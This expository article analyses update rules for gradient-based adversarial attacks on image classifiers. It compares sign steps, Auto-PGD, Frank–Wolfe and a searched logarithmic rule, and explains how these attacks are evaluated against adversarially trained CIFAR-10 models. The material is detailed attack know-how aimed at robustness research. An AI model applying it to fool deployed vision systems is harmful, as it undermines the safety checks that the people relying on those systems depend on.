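# Sign-based and log-based update rules in adversarial attacks, and what their transfer to defended models shows

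## Gradient attacks, defended models and two meanings of transfer

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it the wrong label. Most attacks do this in repeated steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, and uses a formula called the update rule to convert it into a change to the image. The usual rule keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated search through mathematical expressions for better rules. Many of the best ones it found contained a logarithm. The paper's log rule matched the strongest hand-made rule on nine classifiers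 built to resist adversarial inputs, although the search had used only one of them. Sign and log rules share components that affect how much this result shows about the log rule and how much it shows about the nine classifiers.

A classifier of this sort is a neural network f that takes an image x and returns one number, a logit, for each of K classes. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The literature often calls each of these numbers a pixel.) The softmax function turns the logits z(1), …, z(K) into probabilities,

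p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j),

and the cross-entropy loss for an image of correct class y is L = −log p(y). A confident right answer has a loss near 0; a network that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it, using the input gradient: the list of derivatives of L with respect to each pixel. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

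∇L = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(k) ∇z(k), with the sum over the wrong classes k ≠ y.

Following this direction lowers the correct class's logit and raises each other logit in proportion to that class's current probability. As p(y) approaches 1, all these coefficients approach 0. A very confident network's gradient can therefore round to exactly zero in finite-precision arithmetic, even when a small change to the input would make the network misclassify it.

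### The attack loop

The attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε. The most common version, the l-infinity budget, limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. Image files usually record each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, allows each value to move by up to eight levels in either direction. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, while a value of 250 can end only between 242 and 255, the maximum. The permitted inputs form a box around the original image, trimmed at the edges of the valid range.

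The figure 8/255 is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted it for CIFAR-10 in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, along with 4/255 for the larger ImageNet collection. They reasoned that changing each pixel value by at most these amounts should not change an image's true label. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses 8/255 as its default.

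Misclassification is all-or-nothing and offers no slope to climb. The attacker therefore substitutes the loss and tries to solve a constrained maximisation problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

Cross-entropy loss is an imperfect substitute for misclassification. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 20% and every other class about 9%. The prediction is right, with a loss of 1.6. If the network instead gives the correct class 45% and one rival 55%, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.8. Some attacks therefore replace cross-entropy with a loss that compares the correct class's logit with the largest other logit.

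Whatever the loss, the standard method repeats three operations, starting from x or from a random point in the box:

1. Gradient: compute gₜ = ∇L at the current image xₜ.
2. Update rule: compute a direction φ(gₜ).
3. Projection: set xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + η φ(gₜ)).

The step size is η, and P moves any pixel that has left the box to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at 100 and the rule raises it by three levels at each step, it goes to 103, then 106, then 108, the highest permitted value, and stays there.

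The update rule φ appears only in the second line. With φ(g) = g, the loop is ordinary gradient ascent. With φ(g) = sign(g), every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η before projection, which suits a box-shaped limit. A single sign step of length ε is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter sign steps and, despite its name, climbs the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued for it as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A rule can also use past gradients, or use the step number to shrink the steps over time. Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's hand-made attack and the stronger benchmark in the 2022 search, keeps the sign, adds momentum from the previous step, and halves η when progress stalls.

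Wang and colleagues searched over φ and retuned η for each candidate. They held the projection and the 8/255 budget fixed. In the final comparison, they ran each rule once per image for 100 steps. Their results therefore compare ways of using an available gradient.

### Access and defences

Computing that gradient requires white-box access, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights as well as any defence around it. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without gradient access can estimate the gradients from repeated queries, or run the loop on a surrogate model and hope that the result also fools the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha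 and colleagues (2016) used a surrogate to attack a network hosted by the company MetaMind. They trained the surrogate on the labels that the service returned for synthetic images, and the service misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with it.

A threat model combines such an assumption about knowledge with a set of permitted changes. Croce and colleagues assume full white-box access, as do Wang and colleagues in practice. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker when testing a defence, because a defence that works only while its details are secret may fail once they leak.

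The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, which runs the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues choose the weights θ that minimise the largest loss attainable within the box, averaged over training images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments they approximated this largest loss with seven sign steps of two levels each, in a box of eight levels, and then updated the weights on the altered images. A wide residual network that reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training scored 87.3% on clean images after adversarial training, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later models have improved on both figures but remain less accurate on clean images than undefended models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 and found average accuracies of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model reached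 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, while the best undefended classifier reached 99.5% on clean images.

A defender can instead wrap an ordinary network in a defense without changing the network itself. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write a common form of this as f(g(x)), where f is the network and g is a preprocessor that alters the image only slightly and ideally removes the adversarial change. Other wrappers randomly transform each image before classification.

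The difference matters a great deal for a gradient attack. An adversarially trained network is normally still smooth enough for the attacker to differentiate from end to end. A wrapper can place a non-differentiable operation or a source of noise between the image and the network, so the gradient may be missing, wrong or different at every attempt. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that evaluates them reliably. All nine models in the 2022 test owe their resistance to training, and none uses a wrapper.

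### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly at every point of the permitted box. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack that finds a misclassified point inside the box proves that the image is not robust, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, though these are often far below the true value.

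The upper bound on robust accuracy can vary widely with the attack used. Carmon2019, the model on which Wang and colleagues ran their search, classifies 89.69% of clean test images correctly. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 66.63% with a random-search attack that uses no gradients, 61.74% with APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and 59.54% with APGD on a loss built from logit differences. AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, gave 59.53%, counting an image as broken if any of the four succeeded. For another model in the same evaluation, a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, APGD gave 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the logit-based loss. Both are valid upper bounds, but the cross-entropy figure is useless as an estimate of that model's robust accuracy.

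Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case loss and its loss under that attack. They found large gaps in networks wrapped in defences. Under stronger attacks, accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10 for PixelDefend, which cleans the image before classification, and from 36% to below 1% for a randomised ImageNet defence. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47%. Such gaps often result from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but adversarial inputs still exist within the perturbation budget.

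Wang and colleagues report attack success rates, which in their test equal 100% minus robust accuracy. Their success rate for APGD on Carmon2019 is 38.22%, close to the 38.26% implied by Croce and Hein's robust accuracy of 61.74%. This agreement shows that the rate covers all 10,000 test images, including the 10.31% that the network misclassifies without an attack. Counting only the images it classified correctly before the attack would give a success rate of about 31%.

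On Carmon2019, replacing PGD's sign rule with the searched log rule raised the success rate from 37.83% to 38.35%, about half a percentage point. By comparison, giving APGD the logit-based loss and having it target nine wrong classes in turn lowered measured robust accuracy by 2.2 points.

### Rule transfer and example transfer

When Wang and colleagues write that their rules transfer to other defended models, they mean rule transfer, in which a rule chosen on one network also works on another. The attacker carries over only the formula φ and restarts the loop on the new network with that network's own gradients, so access is white-box throughout. For instance, the rule found by searching on Carmon2019 had a success rate of 48.32% on Engstrom2019, an adversarially trained network with a different architecture, compared with 47.76% for PGD.

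Most of the literature uses "transfer" in a different sense. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define it as the effectiveness against a target model of an attack developed on a surrogate. The attacker makes the altered image without using the target's gradients, then applies it to the target. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD with the defended network's own gradients cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Examples made on a separately trained copy with the same defence cut it to 64.2%, while those made on a copy with ordinary training lowered it only to 86.0%.

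The two kinds of transfer can succeed or fail independently because they depend on different things. Demontis and colleagues trace example transfer to three factors: the size of the target's input gradients, the alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's, and the variability of the surrogate's loss surface. Alignment doesn't matter for an update rule that receives fresh gradients from each new model. The rule's transfer depends on whether those gradients are informative and whether its formula suits their typical pattern of signs and magnitudes.

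The evidence on logarithms covers both kinds of transfer. The nine-model comparison by Wang and colleagues concerns rule transfer. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also replaces the sign function with a formula containing a logarithm, but it aims for example transfer, which means making images that fool models other than the one that supplied the gradients. Success at example transfer is not evidence that a log rule would find more adversarial inputs on a defended model when using that model's own gradients. The failure of transferred examples also does not establish that a model is robust. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

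## Why the sign of the gradient is often enough

The sign rule gives the best single step under a per-pixel budget if the loss is close to linear over the length of that step, even though the rule discards every magnitude in the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived the rule from this assumption in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and named the one-step attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

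Write δ for the change to the image and g for the gradient. If the loss is linear near x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

Each pixel contributes its own term, gᵢδᵢ, and the budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. A positive gᵢ calls for δᵢ = ε and a negative one for δᵢ = −ε, so the best change is

δ = ε sign(g), and the loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

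The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the l1 norm of the gradient. A pixel's magnitude |gᵢ| determines how much that pixel adds to the loss, but not how far it should move. (A pixel close to 0 or 255 moves as far as the valid range allows.)

Suppose an image has three pixels and the budget is eight levels. Raising each pixel by one level changes the loss by 0.100, −0.020 and 0.005 respectively. The table compares the sign step with steps along the plain gradient.

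| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | +8 | −8 | +8 | 1.000 |
| Gradient step, scaled to fit the box | +8 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 0.834 |
| Gradient step five times as long, then projected | +8 | −8 | +2 | 0.970 |

The gradient step that just fits the box uses all of the first pixel's allowance but leaves most of the other two pixels' allowances unused. Lengthening the step and projecting the result back into the box closes most of the gap with the sign step, and at 20 times the original length both reach the same point. The gap can be much wider in a real image. If one of 3,072 pixels has a gradient ten times as large as each of the others, the gradient step that fits the box achieves only about a tenth of the sign step's gain.

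The formula also explains how changes too small to notice can add up. If the average gradient magnitude is m and there are n pixels, the predicted rise in the loss is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. With ε at 8 levels, an average gradient of 0.0001 per level over 3,072 pixels gives a predicted rise of about 2.5, enough to cut the correct class's probability from 90% to about 8%.

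For logistic regression, which classifies an image using a single weighted sum of its pixels, the sign step is exactly the worst change possible within the per-pixel limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by a quarter of its range. The step only approximates the worst change for deeper networks, but with the same limit, it still made a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

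The sign step does not depend on the gradient's scale, since sign(cg) = sign(g) for any positive c. If a network is so confident about one image that its gradient is a thousand times smaller than on another, a plain gradient attack would need a different step size for each, while the sign attack moves every pixel by η on both. The constant c can also differ from pixel to pixel. Replacing the loss with any increasing function of it leaves the step unchanged too, because this multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign for convenience, because it makes the step size simpler to choose. The independence from scale ends when a pixel's gradient is exactly zero, because the sign is then also zero and the pixel does not move.

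### From one step to many

FGSM relies on a single gradient across the whole budget. PGD recomputes the gradient after each short step, so the loss has to be roughly linear only over that step. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) describes PGD as repeatedly solving FGSM's linear problem with an updated gradient. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so more than ten points of apparent robustness came from using one long step.

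Optimisation theory also explains the sign step as a form of steepest ascent, which picks the direction that raises the linearised loss most among all steps of a given length. The direction depends on how one measures length. Euclidean length gives the direction of the gradient g, while measuring a step by its largest change to any pixel gives sign(g).

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this second measure to analyse how much each step must achieve. Let K be a curvature constant such that moving every pixel by at most η changes the gradient by at most Kη in l1 norm. A sign step of length η then raises the loss by at least

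η‖g‖₁ − Kη²/2.

The first term is the linear prediction, and the second is the most that curvature can subtract from it. The guarantee is strongest when the gradient is spread over many pixels, which makes ‖g‖₁ large, and the loss has little curvature. It is positive only if η is below 2‖g‖₁/K, so the safe step length shrinks with the gradient. Full steepest ascent accounts for this by multiplying the sign by ‖g‖₁, a factor that FGSM and PGD omit.

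The other way is the Frank–Wolfe method, which maximises the linearised loss over the entire box. The solution is a corner, ε sign(g), and the method moves the current change part of the way towards it:

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖ ε sign(g), usually with γₖ = 2/(k + 2).

Frank–Wolfe needs no projection because a weighted average of two points in the box also lies in the box. Its first weight is 1, which reproduces FGSM when the attack starts from the original image, and the next weights are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Its steps therefore shrink by design, while PGD, which also uses the sign of the gradient, has no such schedule built in. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) builds attacks on a variant of Frank–Wolfe and proves that they converge at a rate of 1/√T over T steps.

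### The budget, the linearity and the signs

The case for using the sign depends first on how the change to the image is limited. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists the best linear step for three kinds of limit. Under a per-pixel limit, it is ε sign(g). An l2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the best step is εg/‖g‖₂, which preserves the gradient's relative magnitudes. An l1 limit caps the sum of the changes to all pixels, and the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. If the three-pixel image had an l2 limit of eight levels, the gradient step would raise the loss by 0.82 and a sign step of the same Euclidean length by only 0.58.

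Korotkova and Katrutsa tested attacks under two limits on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% accuracy. When each of the 3,072 colour values could change by up to 64/255, FGSM changed nearly all of them and cut accuracy to 20.9%. When the total change to an image was limited to 64/255, ten Frank–Wolfe steps changed about three values per image and left accuracy at 92.08%.

Even a per-pixel budget gives less reason to use the sign when the attack takes many steps, because it limits how far each pixel ends up from its original value, not how far it moves in any one step. Pixels can therefore move at different speeds, and a rule that weights them by gradient could follow a better path within the budget. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) make a version of this objection in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*. They point out that sign(g) can lie at a wide angle to g (45 degrees in the three-pixel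 example) and propose keeping the magnitudes. The optimality argument therefore applies fully to FGSM, but for PGD it shows only that each step is the best among steps that move no pixel by more than η.

The next premise is that the loss is nearly linear. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear parts, so the space of images divides into regions within which the logits are exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM examples lay in different regions, and that the line between them crossed more region boundaries than lines in random directions did. This refutes the strict claim that networks are linear around an image. The sign step doesn't require exact linearity, because the sign of the gradient at a pixel can stay the same across many boundaries if each crossing changes the gradient only a little.

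This weaker condition holds less well farther from the original image. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. As the perturbation grew, it correlated less with the gradient at the original image. Some successful perturbations pointed against that gradient, so a linear approximation at the original image would have predicted a lower loss. PGD takes short steps, so it relies on each linear approximation only near the point where it computed the gradient.

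Finally, the signs have to be right, though not all of them. If the attacker gets some signs wrong, the linear gain becomes

ε × (sum of |gᵢ| over correct signs − sum of |gᵢ| over wrong signs).

A wrong sign on a low-gradient pixel barely reduces the increase in loss. In an experiment in *Prior Convictions* (2018), 20% of the signs, chosen at random, matched the true gradient and the rest were random. A single step with these signs still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all signs were correct, and the expected linear increase in loss was a fifth of what it would have been with every sign correct.

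Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, extended the test to three standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They sampled 1,000 images from each and gave the 30% of pixels with the largest gradients the correct signs and the rest random signs. One step then made the networks misclassify about 70% of the images they had classified correctly. The same procedure was much weaker on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under an l2 budget. They also found that most pixels had gradients of similar magnitude. This makes the magnitudes less informative and helps to explain why discarding them does so little harm.

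These networks had no defence, however, and the CIFAR-10 budget was 12 levels rather than the usual eight. A full sign step on an undefended network raises the loss far more than misclassification requires, so the attack can lose most of that increase and still succeed. On an adversarially trained network, the margin is much smaller. The experiments show that sign attacks tolerate errors on undefended networks, but they could tolerate considerably less error on defended ones.

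### How often the answer is a corner

A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every pixel has moved by the full ε in one direction or the other. If strong adversarial examples also lie at corners, the attacker mostly has to choose signs. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of eight levels. They found that most pixel changes ended at plus or minus eight, and they saw a similar pattern on ImageNet.

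This evidence is partly circular, because a sign attack pushes pixels to the limit by construction. With steps of two levels and a budget of eight, any pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

Attacks that change every pixel by either +ε or −ε provide a better test, since they show what an attacker loses by ignoring smaller changes. Moon and colleagues searched these corners of the allowed range by switching groups of pixels between the two values and keeping changes that raised the loss. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, this gradient-free local search reached slightly higher losses than PGD. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) compared five attacks that use only a network's outputs and found that those restricted to corners generally worked better.

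*GreedyPixel* (2025) presents an attack that goes through an image one pixel at a time and tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for the pixel's three colour values. Its white-box version succeeded on 16.5%, 14.0% and 21.4% of images against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% for AutoAttack. Restricting each changed value to two possibilities therefore lowered the attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point on these networks.

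### Why fixed sign steps do not settle

The main objection to the sign rule is that it can keep overshooting when a pixel's best value lies inside the box. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has risen by three levels, and the attack moves two levels at a time from zero. The pixel goes to 2, then 4, then back to 2, and keeps alternating until the attack ends. A plain gradient step would shrink as the slope flattened near the peak, but a sign step stays the same length.

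Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, explain this by rewriting the sign. Since sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ/|gᵢ| for any non-zero gradient,

η sign(gᵢ) = (η/|gᵢ|) gᵢ.

A sign step is an ordinary gradient step whose step size for pixel i is η/|gᵢ|. When the gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.001 near a peak, this step size grows a hundredfold. Standard convergence proofs require step sizes that shrink, and earlier work proved that sign methods can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the same behaviour when they minimised a simple quadratic function with fixed sign steps. The method made fast progress at first and then began to oscillate.

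For a white-box attack the damage is usually limited. Pixels held at the boundary of the box do not oscillate, and a pixel that oscillates around a fixed maximum inside the box stays within about one step of it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This does not prove that PGD finds the highest loss in the box, since every run used the same kind of step and could fall short in the same way.

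Tao and colleagues report a more severe failure. They made adversarial examples on one ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The iterative sign attack's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with 20.

Overfitting to the surrogate could explain this transfer result, even if the attack succeeded in raising the surrogate's own loss. In a separate ten-step comparison, the iterative attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.7% of images but Inception-v3 on only 18.5%. AutoAttack, a stronger white-box attack, fooled Inception-v3 on just 13.9%. Tao and colleagues describe overfitting in their supplementary experiments. They also define the attack's step length as ε divided by the total number of steps, so steps would shrink from eight levels in a two-step run to 0.8 in a 20-step run. Any problem caused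 by overshooting should therefore have lessened as the number of steps increased.

### Steps that can only shrink

Their remedy gives every pixel a multiplier, d, that can fall during the attack but never rise. At each step, the attack divides the new gradient by its l1 norm and adds it to a weighted sum, m, of earlier gradients. It then sets

dₜ,ᵢ = min(1/|mᵢ|, dₜ₋₁,ᵢ), starting from d₀,ᵢ = 1,

and moves the pixel by α d m, where α is the base step size. Suppose that m for one pixel is 2, then 0.5, then −0.2. A sign rule would move the pixel by α, α and −α. Under the new rule, d drops to 0.5 at the first step and stays there, so the moves are α, 0.25α and −0.1α. The attack can now settle, because a shrinking gradient no longer inflates the implied step size.

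Under this rule, a pixel whose m never exceeds 1 keeps d = 1 and moves in proportion to m, which restores the magnitudes that the sign removes. The published normalisation would make this the usual case. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so after division by the l1 norm, entries average less than 0.00001 in magnitude. The printed algorithm would then take plain gradient steps too small to have much effect. Dividing by the average magnitude instead would bring typical entries close to 1, where the multiplier works as intended.

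Tao and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest loss in the box and the loss their method reaches shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem requires a bounded gradient and a concave loss, which has no separate peaks with a dip between them. It also requires α to fall as 1/√t and the influence of past gradients to fade, and it applies to the average of all points visited. In the experiments, however, α was constant and the attack returned its last point.

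Concavity is the hardest of these conditions to accept. Tao and colleagues defend it by arguing that the box is small and that a successful example has a higher loss than the original image, but a convex function can also rise across a small box. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips between separate local maxima inside the box, which a concave function cannot do. The theorem therefore shows that decaying steps stop oscillation in problems that meet its conditions, but it doesn't guarantee this for a neural network.

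The gains were clearest on undefended targets. With adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, replacing the sign in a momentum attack with the new rule raised the success rate from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3. Across eight defended targets, the average gain was only about 1.3 percentage points. The success rate rose from 38.9% to 42.6% against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels, and from 40.7% to 41.1% on an adversarially trained network. It fell from 17.4% to 16.2% against HGD, which tries to remove adversarial noise before classification.

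The two attacks also differed in step length. The sign attack used α = ε/T, while the new one multiplied this by a factor chosen from the range 2 to 4. Success rose with that factor and levelled off above 2, so part of the improvement may come from longer steps or restored magnitudes. All the results on defended models come from transferred examples, not white-box attacks.

### How Auto-PGD adapts its steps

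APGD addresses the same weakness in white-box attacks but keeps the sign. Croce and Hein observed that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps do not give better final results. Their method therefore starts with large steps to explore the box.

Each iteration first computes an ordinary projected sign step, z, and then blends it with the previous movement:

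z = P(xₖ + η sign(g)),
xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The second term is the momentum. If the sign of a pixel's gradient has just flipped, the two terms partly cancel, which damps the oscillation. The initial step size is 2ε, or 16 levels for a budget of eight, which is enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other before the two terms are combined.

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent. APGD halves η at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

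1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The previous checkpoint left η unchanged, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

In the first stretch, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must raise the loss to satisfy the first test. After each halving, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. Seven halvings by step 93 would reduce the step size from 16 levels to an eighth of a level. A pixel that had been jumping back and forth across a peak could then settle close to it. Because APGD also stores the best point, later oscillation cannot undo earlier progress. The user chooses only the number of steps. The searched log rule also has a form of decay, but its schedule is fixed in the formula and does not depend on the loss.

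Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD, which had momentum and a step size of ε/4, so adapting the step size lowered the average by less than one percentage point. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to a loss based on logit differences lowered it by 5.5 points, to 48.53%.

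## What the searched log rule computes

The searched log rule, log(|decay + sign(g)|), uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size. At each step, a pixel gets one of two fixed moves, depending on that sign, and both moves shrink to zero by the end of the attack. It is therefore a sign rule with a decay schedule and an unintended imbalance between upward and downward moves.

### How the search built and scored rules

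Wang and colleagues represent an update rule as a tree of operators and inputs. The log rule's tree has five nodes. The top node takes the logarithm of the absolute value of a sum, and the node below it computes that sum by adding a decay term to the sign of the gradient g. The search builds a rule from the top down, adding operators until every branch ends in an input.

It had 27 pieces to work with. Seven are functions of one argument: negation, exp(x), log|x|, √|x|, sign(x), a clip that limits values to ±0.003, and a function that sets a random tenth of the entries to zero. Five combine two arguments: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. The other 15 are inputs, including g, g² and g³, running averages of all three, the signs of g and of its running average, and the constants 1 and 2. The inputs also include the outputs of Adam and RMSprop, two standard rules for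 training networks, and three decay schedules. Two of these schedules appear in the published attack rules. If t is the current step and T the total number of steps, they are

linear decay: ld = 1 − t/T,
cosine decay: cd = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)).

Both fall from 1 to 0, but cosine decay falls slowly at first and again at the end.

To choose the top operator, the search places a candidate at the top, completes the rest of the expression at random, and scores the finished rule. It keeps the operator whose completions have the highest average score, then chooses the next piece of the expression in the same way. The search runs 32 evaluations at each of four levels, for a total budget of 128, and the best rules, about five, go on to a longer evaluation.

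Most random expressions make useless update rules, so the search filters them before spending an evaluation. It forbids redundant combinations such as log(exp(x)). It also feeds each new rule a fixed random vector and compares the output with those of earlier rules, which exposes duplicates written in different forms. A further test replaces the gradient with vectors u of random Gaussian numbers and requires

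average of cos(φ(u), u) > 0.15,

where the cosine measures how closely the rule's output φ(u) points in the direction of u. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. The test needs no network, so rejecting a rule costs almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues ran each surviving candidate for 20 steps against Carmon2019, the search model, using 400 images to choose the step size η and 4,800 to measure the success rate. The search took about a day on one consumer graphics card. For the final comparison, they lengthened the attack to 100 steps and chose η again from nine values between 0.001 and 1, using 1,000 test images. The decay schedules depend only on the fraction t/T, so they scale to the longer attack.

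### Why a logarithm came out on top

Wang and colleagues were surprised that the search tended to choose log|x| over sign(x) as the top operator. The structure of the search space partly explains this. With sign at the top, every pixel where the inner expression is non-zero moves by exactly η, so the rule cannot shrink its steps. With a logarithm at the top, a decay term inside the expression can change the step size. Comparing the two operators therefore partly meant comparing rules that could shrink their steps with rules that could not.

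The search space also included a plain decayed sign step, cd × sign(g), which is shorter than the log rule. This step may have lost because it did worse, or because the search hardly sampled that branch. With 27 options for the top piece, 32 evaluations allow little more than one completion each, though the filters leave more for the options that survive them. Once the search had fixed the logarithm as the top piece, every later evaluation in that run also began with one. The large number of log rules among the winners is therefore weaker evidence for logarithms than it first appears.

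It is also unclear how much the tree search contributed. Wang and colleagues compared it with random sampling from the same space on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The summed training loss was 59.25 ± 2.50 with the tree search and 60.25 ± 2.99 with random sampling, a difference well within the spread over four runs. Test accuracy was 89.43% with the tree search and 88.02% with random sampling. They did not repeat the comparison on the attack task, so random sampling with the same filters might also have found the log rule.

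### Two moves per step

The published attack rules are

cosine version: log(|cd + sign(g)|),
cubic version: log(|cd + exp(g³) sign(g)|),
linear version: log(|ld + sign(RMSprop)|).

The paper gives these formulas without analysing them, but a short derivation shows what they do. Start with the cosine version. Write s for the sign of a pixel's gradient, which is +1 or −1, and c for the current value of the decay, between 0 and 1. (A gradient of exactly zero is a special case, which matters under gradient masking.) If s = +1, the output is log(1 + c), which is positive. If s = −1, it is log(1 − c), which is negative and always larger in size. Taking half the difference and half the sum of these two values gives

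log|c + s| = s artanh(c) + ½ log(1 − c²),

where artanh(c) = ½ log((1 + c)/(1 − c)).

The first term is an ordinary sign step of size artanh(c), which falls to zero as c does. The second term does not contain s, so it changes every pixel value by the same amount, which is negative for any c between 0 and 1. If the attack adds the rule's output to the image, as PGD does, this term darkens the whole image slightly at every step.

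The table gives the values for a 100-step attack with cosine decay, before multiplication by η. The last column shows the cosine in the Gaussian test.

| Step t | Decay c | Move if gradient is positive | Move if gradient is negative | Sign part | Common shift | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | +0.693 | −8.307 | 4.500 | −3.807 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.976 | +0.681 | −3.710 | 2.196 | −1.515 | 0.66 |
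| 25 | 0.854 | +0.617 | −1.921 | 1.269 | −0.652 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.500 | +0.405 | −0.693 | 0.549 | −0.144 | 0.77 |
| 75 | 0.146 | +0.137 | −0.158 | 0.148 | −0.011 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.024 | +0.0242 | −0.0248 | 0.0245 | −0.0003 | 0.80 |

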